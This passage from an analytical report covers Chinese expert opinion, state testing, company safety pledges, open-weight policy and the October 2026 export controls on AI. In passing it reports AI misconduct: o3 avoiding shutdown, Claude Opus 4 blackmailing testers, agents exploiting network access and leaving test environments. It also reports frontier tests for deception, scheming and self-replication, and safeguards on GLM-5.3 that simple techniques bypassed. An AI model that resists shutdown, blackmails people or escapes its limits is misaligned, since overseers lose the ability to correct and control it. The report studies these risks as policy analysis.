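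Xue Lan and Fu Ying focus more on how governments should cooperate than on how an AI might escape control. Xue signed the 2023 paper that warned of extinction and led the drafting of a Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good. At the panel with Sanders, Xue said that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles that already included making AI safe and controllable. In a February 2025 newspaper article, Fu argued that cooperation on AI safety "must transcend geopolitical interference", which was both a call for shared research and a criticism of American policy. Scholars at Fu's Tsinghua centre, CISS, describe AI as a possible source of systemic risk in cyber operations, biology, warfare and disinformation, and cite that risk in calling for talks between China and the United States.

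Yao, Xue and Fu also sign joint statements with foreign scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yao helps to convene. At a meeting in Beijing in early 2024 the participants agreed on five things that AI systems should never do:

- copy or improve themselves without human approval;
- seek power;
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks;
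- deceive their makers.

They also proposed that governments and companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Other well-known Chinese figures, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, have suggested minimum shares between 10 and 20 per cent of funding or staff. Premier Li Qiang had spoken of "red lines" for AI at Davos that January, and Concordia AI summarises the remark as about existential risks. That paraphrase goes further than the published speeches of other Chinese leaders, and without Li's full wording it is not strong evidence that he was worried about extinction.

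In their July 2025 "Shanghai Consensus", the participants wrote that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. Concordia AI points out that the group's earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. TC260 made the same change between its 2024 and 2026 frameworks.

### Builders who want faster safety work

Zhou Bowen and Huang Tiejun lead laboratories that build advanced AI, and both want stronger safety work alongside faster development. Zhou says the aim should change from making AI safe to making "safe AI", so that developers design safety in from the start. At WAIC in 2025, Zhou proposed five levels of general AI with a safety standard for each. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities, but notes that the laboratory's "safe by design" model is trained much like other advanced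 models.

Huang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has thought about superhuman machines since at least 2015. In an article that year he said he hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. They attributed these risks to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They called evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give a machine human values, but wrote in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult.

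Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 Huang preferred to speed up defences, arguing that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. Huang has also called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubts that it will happen. Logogram notes that the academy Huang chairs has not become a major producer of safety research.

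Huang also distinguishes sudden risks from gradual ones. A nuclear explosion alerts everyone to the danger at once, while chemical fertilisers pollute slowly and the damage is hard to measure. Huang puts the flood of low-quality AI text in the second group. On this view, bad information is a serious long-term danger even though it will never cause a single sudden catastrophe.

### The case for starting with present harms

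Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, makes the clearest argument for putting present dangers first. Even before ChatGPT, Zhang called the faults of AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". In a 2022 speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". As evidence, Zhang cited neural networks that nobody can fully explain, biased algorithms and deepfakes used for fraud. Zhang dismissed the idea that AI would help people make weapons, a risk that TC260 listed two years later.

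Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if machines develop consciousness, so Zhang disagrees with Zeng and Yao mostly about which risks should take priority. Zhang recommends binding law to address deliberate misuse, and thorough evaluation and supervision, from research to use, to address accidents. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

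Named Chinese scientists who reject talk of extinction outright are hard to find in English-language collections, partly because of how those collections are compiled. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements about advanced AI and extreme risks from technical and policy leaders in both countries, while MIRI looked for promising signals in its own compilation. A scientist who spends a career on biased medical software and never mentions superintelligence will not appear in either. Eight famous experts therefore cannot be taken to represent the whole field, and the unnamed experts who told Geopolitechs that people can simply limit an agent's permissions may represent a larger group.

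Some Chinese writing on superintelligence also has little to do with preventing a disaster. In a report on AI ethics, scholars at Fudan University treat superintelligence as a risk that bears on human existence, but they propose that people and robots make ethical contracts and that humans deliberate over any remaining conflicts.

### CAICT puts loss of control below data leaks

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page study that weighed AGI against more familiar risks. One of its several categories of AI risk covers "frontier risks" at the level of the model, and CAICT names two. One is "alignment resistance", in which a model resists attempts to make it follow human intentions. The other is self-awareness, which CAICT illustrates with AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. That example is weak, because programs can exchange data in an efficient code without being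 aware of anything.

CAICT then suggests setting priorities by three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China reports the results:

| Priority | Reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious consequences, high likelihood, already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries |
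| Medium to low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited reach or very early technology | Applications at the proof-of-concept stage |

The method underrates distant catastrophes. Suppose a data leak would do 1 unit of damage and has a 90 per cent chance, while a loss-of-control accident would do 10,000 units and has a 0.1 per cent chance. Multiplying damage by likelihood gives 0.9 for the leak and 10 for the accident, so the accident should come first, but CAICT puts the leak first. Its third variable adds to the effect, because an immature technology is also unlikely to cause harm soon, so a future risk is marked down twice for the same reason.

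CAICT's order of priorities is defensible. Regulators can reduce data leaks today with known methods, while nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so money spent on leaks may achieve more. CAICT also asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its method allows priorities to change, and the models that left their test environments in 2026 are evidence that at least the milder forms of loss of control are more likely than CAICT assumed in 2025.

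Other parts of the study also lean towards present problems. CAICT says foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) highlights a finding that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT labelled "a new type of content security risk". The study does treat AI-aided cyberattacks as a serious danger, and supports this with tests of coding models. It does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them at WAIC four months earlier.

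CAICT's yearly reports for industry show that expert attention has not moved steadily towards catastrophe. In December 2024 CAICT wrote that the world's understanding of AI risk was becoming more forward-looking and systemic. Its next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), said that attention had moved from "macro" risks to the concrete safety problems that hold industry back. Part of its evidence came from events abroad, such as the French decision to rename the 2025 "safety summit" an "action summit". CAICT added that the older harms (data security, bias, invented facts and emotional dependence) remained unsolved and that wider use of AI was making them worse.

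The same 2026 report contains some of CAICT's most detailed material on misbehaving models. It cites an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stop testers from switching it off. Like TC260, CAICT treats these cases as product faults, discussing them in the same passage as hallucination and errors in combining text with images. Although it had just recommended ranking risks by their likelihood, CAICT also concedes that companies can hardly calculate the probability of events such as job replacement or the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons.

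### Human survival in Wuzhen

In the same month as CAICT's 58-page study, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts gave catastrophic risk much more weight in their work for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises each year in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The group warned that AI could endanger strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". It discussed weapons misuse and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

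The experts proposed a system centred on the United Nations. Countries would agree on joint limits for AI in sensitive weapons research and share tools for testing models and warning one another. If they identified a catastrophic risk, they could use emergency procedures to suspend dangerous experiments and stop a model's deployment. Such a power would be very costly for AI companies, and no binding Chinese rule contains anything like it.

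Near-term and systemic risks also feature prominently in the World Internet Conference report. In the Chinese text, the experts begin with opaque algorithms, cyberattacks and failures that spread between energy, transport, finance and communications, and end with risks to human survival. They cite a 118 per cent rise in deepfakes in 2024.

*AI Safety in China* finds much more emphasis on frontier safety than in the conference's earlier publications, and suggests that the CAC's closeness to the conference could give the experts some influence on the regulator. But although officials allowed the warning at the conference, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not address AI safety.

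Zeng's text differs from CAICT's because the writers and their audiences were different. Zeng had been warning about extinction for years and was writing with foreign colleagues for an international audience. CAICT advises an industry ministry and Chinese companies, which need to know what to fix first. Either text alone would give a misleading idea of Chinese expert opinion in November 2025.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

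In February 2025, the experts most worried about catastrophe launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. They launched it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

Singer and colleagues trace the origin of China's AI safety network to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese scientists welcomed the suggestion that China should have an institute too. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight followed in July, and some observers took it as a sign that the leadership would agree to one. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and some set up their own institutes or websites. The eventual solution was a network that included the main candidates,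 so the government did not have to choose among them.

The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT. Zeng, Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen are among the leading figures, and Fu Ying has been the main public spokesperson. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body, is also a member despite having done little previous work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent development interests.

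Even the organization's name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"). The Chinese name is also more accurate, because the organization is a network of institutions that keep their own staff and functions.

In its founding document, the Association calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It has no power to set such thresholds in China or to require companies to submit models for testing. Its individual members still do the model evaluation that the British and American institutes do themselves. As of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua.

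The government's role in the Association was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng said publicly that its members had founded it "with the support of the government". Huo spoke at a three-hour session that the Association ran at WAIC, the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus on safety. Companies' updated safety pledges came out at the same event.

Singer and colleagues think that the experts are sincere, but that the government's support probably comes mainly from its wish to take part in global discussions. The structure fits that reading, since a state that wanted to restrain its own developers would have begun with inspectors and a budget. A former vice foreign minister and a Turing Award winner are better suited to giving China a respected voice abroad. One obstacle to international work is that the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, a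 trade blacklist, in March 2025. The listing may discourage American researchers from contact even where the law allows it.

### Papers, forums and polls

Chinese research on frontier safety grew quickly after 2023. Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before its May 2024 report, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months, for a total of roughly 130. It included preprints and published papers on large models or AI for scientific research if Chinese authors had contributed substantially.

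The number of safety papers can rise two and a half times without their share of research growing. If Chinese researchers published 300 papers a month on large models in the earlier period and 750 in the later one, for example, safety papers would make up 2 per cent in both periods (6 of 300 and 15 of 750). The total number of Chinese AI papers is unlikely to have grown that fast in half a year, but the number on large models may have, because many researchers switched to them after the release of ChatGPT. The switch also affects the count directly, because a team that tested the security of small image classifiers in early 2023 and of chatbots in early 2024 would be counted only in 2024, even if its interest in safety had stayed the same.

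Not all the papers concern catastrophe. Concordia AI's categories include watermarks and deepfake detection, which address present harms, and attacks that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, which could lead to present harms or catastrophe. The content of the tests is better evidence of a new interest in catastrophic risk. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test that checks models for power-seeking and self-awareness, and the Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench has questions on biological and chemical harm. Concordia AI contrasts this work with earlier evaluations of toxicity, bias and content.

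Changes in counting rules can reverse an apparent trend. Concordia AI's list of key research groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, while the number of papers was rising, because Concordia had raised its standard for inclusion.

WAIC had 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100 smaller forums that year. Although the number hardly changed, the Association's plenary gave safety a more prominent place on the programme.

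No one appears to have published a keyword count of Chinese policy texts that separates near-term harms from catastrophic risks, or a representative survey of Chinese AI researchers. A keyword count would be hard to interpret because Chinese writers use *shikong* ("loss of control") loosely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature.

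Opinion polls are also weak evidence. In early March 2024 a poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63 per cent of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and the pollsters did not explain what "loss of control" meant or ask how people weighed the danger against the benefits. At that time, Concordia AI knew of no Chinese poll on AI with a fully representative sample. From the polls available, it cautiously concluded that the public thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and that advanced AI could cause human extinction but people could control the danger.

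## What state testing and company practice show

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark for Chinese AI models since April 2024. The first version covered the content of a model's answers, its resistance to attacks such as prompt injection (planted instructions that hijack a model), and the safety of applications. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0, which adds three more categories. One, "frontier safety", covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The other two cover agents and the use of AI in sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

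CAICT has tested much less than it has listed. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT published results in 2025 only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, so its coverage narrowed before it expanded. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it was unclear when the full set of frontier tests would follow.

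Companies choose whether to register their models for testing. CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates. The 2026 tests that ChinAI highlights cover products on sale, such as coding models, smartphones and platforms for building models. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which saves companies from embarrassment but also means customers can't use the results to avoid the worst models.

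### The red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is also state-backed, has gone further than CAICT in testing for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, as a model for other developers to adopt. The first tests based on it covered seven risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
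- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that runs without human control;
- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The framework has two thresholds for such risks. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the red lines for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers check models against these thresholds using benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology. The laboratory had proposed the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) as an extension of safety policies like Anthropic's. It ran its tests with software from the British AI safety institute.

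The thresholds divide models into three zones. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the zones to open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access. The table compares the two versions.

| Zone | Model the developer controls | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment and monitoring | Publish the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, or access only for approved users |
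| Red | Suspend development or deployment | Suspend the release; if the weights are already out, rely on hosting platforms and other outsiders |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model should count as reaching each threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and the developer has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. They weigh these risks against society's ability to defend itself, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They leave loss of control out of the adapted framework because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

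In the 2025 tests, every recent model fell into the green or yellow zone. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has harder cyberattack scenarios and examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. Its five areas do not include biological or chemical weapons. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own frontier-risk benchmark the same month.

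This work is stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe than a new entry in a catalogue of risks, because it takes staff and computing power. But the laboratory cannot stop another company from releasing a model, and a red line has no effect on a developer that hasn't adopted it. If the red lines become binding, it will most likely be through TC260, whose AI standards group is chaired by the laboratory's director.

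### What companies promised and what they published

Zhipu and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said there that safety might not be the most pressing problem but was extremely important and needed preparation. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which also found that compliance was uneven worldwide.

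Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, which closely resembled the Seoul text. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and protect data. The China AI Safety and Development Association renewed the pledge in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". DeepSeek did not sign the renewal. Thirteen companies signed a further pledge on agents in February 2026.

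Concordia AI checked what 13 leading Chinese developers had disclosed by mid-2025. Nine had published technical reports on their models, and three of those included safety test results. None reported results on weapons misuse or loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). Some companies may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders could not confirm this.

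Companies also disclose little about accidents. Chinese rules require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The technical papers that Colville examined describe agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed a company's internal systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside party, which could mean that no such incident has happened or that nobody has published one.

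### Two ways to rate developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI developers on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the Chinese companies' grades with those of the top-ranked company.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
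|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades for current harms, where they beat Meta, which ranked above them overall. That domain includes privacy, watermarks and performance on standard safety benchmarks, and Chinese regulators already require companies to address the first two. None of the three companies had published a full safety framework. The reviewers described leaving the matter to the government as "complete passivity" towards existential risk.

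The index is a good measure of what companies disclose and promise, but a weaker measure of how dangerous their models are. Some indicators, such as taking part in the G7's reporting process or signing the European Union's code of practice, also favour Western companies. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, where it could describe practices that the others may have kept private.

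Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs benchmarks on models from 15 developers worldwide, covering cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index reflects both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so a very capable model with weak safeguards has a high index. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded rose by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

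These figures reflect only the worst model to date, so they cannot fall even if most new models are safer. The indices of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models peaked early and then declined in the first three domains, while those of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. The indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

Loss of control is the hardest of the four to measure. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning, since a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do. On one honesty test, 30 per cent of models scored below 50 out of 100, but a low score doesn't show that a model would resist shutdown. AI Safety in China reported that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that the indices had risen severalfold, but changes in the tests may account for part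 of that jump, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July.

### Why Beijing favours open weights

China's policy on open-weight models is the clearest test of whether it would give up benefits for safety, because Chinese companies benefit greatly from publishing these models. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. In his WAIC speech the day after the launch, Xi urged his audience to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

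The official slogan Xi used, "open source and openness" (开源开放), dates from the 2017 plan. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that it refers broadly to sharing technology and is not a specific promise about model weights. Companies still acted on the slogan. Two days after the speech, Alibaba said its Qwen-3.8 model would be open, although the previous version had been closed.

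The official case for openness is mostly about industry and diplomacy. Open models help build China's own AI chip industry and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. For start-ups, open release attracts investors and talent. It also helps them reach users when they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out.

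Openness has safety benefits too. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws, and defenders can adapt it to their own networks. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job. Criminals can also use open models for attacks.

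Two legal scholars at Tongji University argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet but might after a jump in capability. They propose setting up a permanent centre to assess the risks and applying the strictest treatment to models that would pose serious threats if used maliciously. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt a similar system of "tiered governance".

### The talks on limits in summer 2026

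While Xi was praising openness, officials were discussing how to restrict it. The commerce ministry had been leading closed-door talks since June, involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from simple registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had decided nothing by July.

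Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Beijing as trying to balance competitiveness, security and controllability. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought it unclear whether concern about misaligned AI or fear of Chinese know-how leaking abroad had prompted the talks.

The other measures under discussion suggest that officials were more concerned about leaks. They considered making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund AI start-ups, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which cites Reuters. Neither measure would make a model less likely to deceive its users or to help someone build a weapon.

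Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicts that safety will matter more as the models improve. It argues that publishing weights made sense while Chinese models were too weak to do much damage, but that an open model with advanced hacking skills would threaten China as well. Transformer thought Chinese models would reach that level within about six months, but Z.ai had to deal with the problem within one month.

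### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 through its own products and its paid interface for developers, but held back the weights for about two weeks of further safety tests and hardening. The company said the model's cyber skills had improved faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

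Selected security partners examined the model first. Z.ai and Chinese security teams also found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai published the weights under a licence that requires some large hosting companies to undergo a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This requirement may restrain a cloud provider but won't restrain a criminal who has the weights.

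Outside tests suggest that the hardening achieved little. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, a record for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos, and that simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Reuters reports both results in *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's tests also suggest that the safeguards are weak.

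Z.ai seems to have delayed publishing the weights mainly for safety, since it cited the danger of misuse and no known rule required it to wait. But it gave up little by waiting, because it could sell access to the model throughout the two weeks and then published the weights as planned. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework. A staged release gives defenders time to repair known flaws, but after that the risk is the same as if the company had published the weights on the first day.

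Z.ai removed from its website a list of the flaws it had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules on disclosing software flaws give the state a say in who learns of them, so the change put state security ahead of public information.

### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data during training to try to prevent dangerous cyber skills. Such filtering suits open models better than teaching them to refuse, because users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, but warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied later.

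Despite the filtering, the model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had a strong incentive to improve. Z.ai had seen GLM-5.3's cyber scores rise as it trained the model more heavily on coding and similar tasks.

Moonshot's motive is harder to establish than Z.ai's. News of the limits came in October 2026, just after the government proposed banning exports of AI with strong offensive cyber skills. A company that wanted to keep publishing its models abroad would have had reason to weaken those skills even if it wasn't concerned about misuse.

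Commercial and legal worries alone can also make a Chinese company less open. In summer 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax published the weights of a video model, MiniMax-H3, under a licence that excluded users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. According to AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West*, Hollywood studios were suing the company, and it explained the exclusions by citing uncertain rules on deepfakes, content and copyright, without citing catastrophic risk.

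### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The public could comment until 15 November, but a requirement that companies register exports of any listed technology in advance took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration and thinks the government is collecting data to decide what to license (*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

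Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, goes through the AI entries. The bans would cover:

- AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself;
- models trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order;
- advanced agents for the military, central government work or critical infrastructure;
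- highly accurate systems for detecting deepfakes in data that crosses China's borders.

A model would need a licence if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the top ten on certain leaderboards. Licences would also apply to models trained on less sensitive "important data", tools that find software flaws, chip designs, computing clusters, and translation systems for languages spoken in China.

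The commerce ministry said that the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry also mentioned the danger of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The first ban fits that explanation. It also restores a reference to self-replication, which TC260 had removed from its generative AI standard, this time in a draft that would bind companies.

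But the ban applies only to exports. A company could still build a self-replicating model and use it in China, where an escape would be just as dangerous. A government whose main fear was loss of control would have regulated development or testing first. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep powerful cyber tools under Chinese control and away from foreign attackers.

Most of the other entries have even less to do with catastrophe. A place in the top ten shows that a model is commercially valuable, and chip designs are valuable to competitors whether or not anyone misuses them. The rules on training data protect state secrets and social stability. Beijing has also used the list as a bargaining tool. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, and has since used the list mainly for materials such as rare earths and magnets. Together, the entries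 suggest that state security and competition shaped the proposal more than fear of an AI that escapes control.

The burden on open-weight developers is also uncertain. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat these exemptions as law before the final list comes out. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the flow of open models alone while making clear that it could stop it. Developers would face a real burden if the ministries refused a licence for a leading open model because of its capabilities.

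## What China says abroad and in state media

On 4 December 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned other countries against using export controls to build a "technological iron curtain". China's commerce ministry had proposed controls on AI exports seven weeks earlier. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) links Guo's remark to American limits on chip sales. Chinese diplomats have tied AI safety to complaints like this since 2023. When they tell foreign audiences about a danger, they usually also call for equal access, respect for sovereignty or a larger role for the United Nations.

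### Risk and access in six texts, 2023 to 2025

The table separates the four texts China wrote alone from the two it negotiated with other governments, the Bletchley Declaration and the nuclear understanding.

| Text | Risks | Development, sovereignty and access |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI that leaves human control; privacy; discrimination; misuse by terrorists and criminals | An equal right to develop AI; no interference in other countries' affairs; no exclusive blocs |
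| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models; cyberattacks, biotechnology and problems of control; bias and privacy | Help for developing countries; room for national differences in regulation |
| Understanding with the United States, November 2024 | Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons; careless military use | A general promise of AI that benefits everyone |
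| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment, testing, data protection, emergency response | Infrastructure, data, open technology and training for poorer countries; respect for sovereignty |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Weapons outside human control | No pursuit of absolute military advantage; free access to technology for peaceful uses |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | Coordination of rules and standards | Joint innovation; a narrower digital divide |

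Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In it, China demanded that AI "always remains under human control", five months before Wang Yi made a similar remark and almost three years before Xi's speech at WAIC. But much of the document concerns relations between states. China asked governments not to use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The CAC makes companies in China keep subversive answers out of their chatbots, and this request applies the same long-standing worry about political content to material from abroad.

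Chinese diplomacy did not move steadily towards catastrophic risk between 2023 and 2025. The strongest language about risk that China endorsed in those years was written by others. At the Bletchley summit, hosted by Britain, China was one of 28 countries that, with the European Union, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its signature shows that the government could accept such language, which is weaker evidence than if China had chosen the words itself. TC260's first catalogue, published ten months later, did not use the word "catastrophic". The Action Plan, which China drafted itself, places safety governance after innovation, industrial use, infrastructure, data and energy, and its passage on safety is mostly about procedures.

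The white paper, issued by the State Council's information office, deals with military AI. China said that weapons must stay under human control, a rule that would limit every army, including its own. It also told major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority, a demand that applies mainly to the United States.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has the least connection to catastrophic risk. Li Qiang proposed it at WAIC in 2025, with Shanghai as the planned headquarters, and the foreign ministry presented it as a response to developing countries' wish to share in the technology. The proposal gave it no power to inspect laboratories or stop a model's release. According to Asia Times (2026), China went on to form AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the 2026 conference.

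### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

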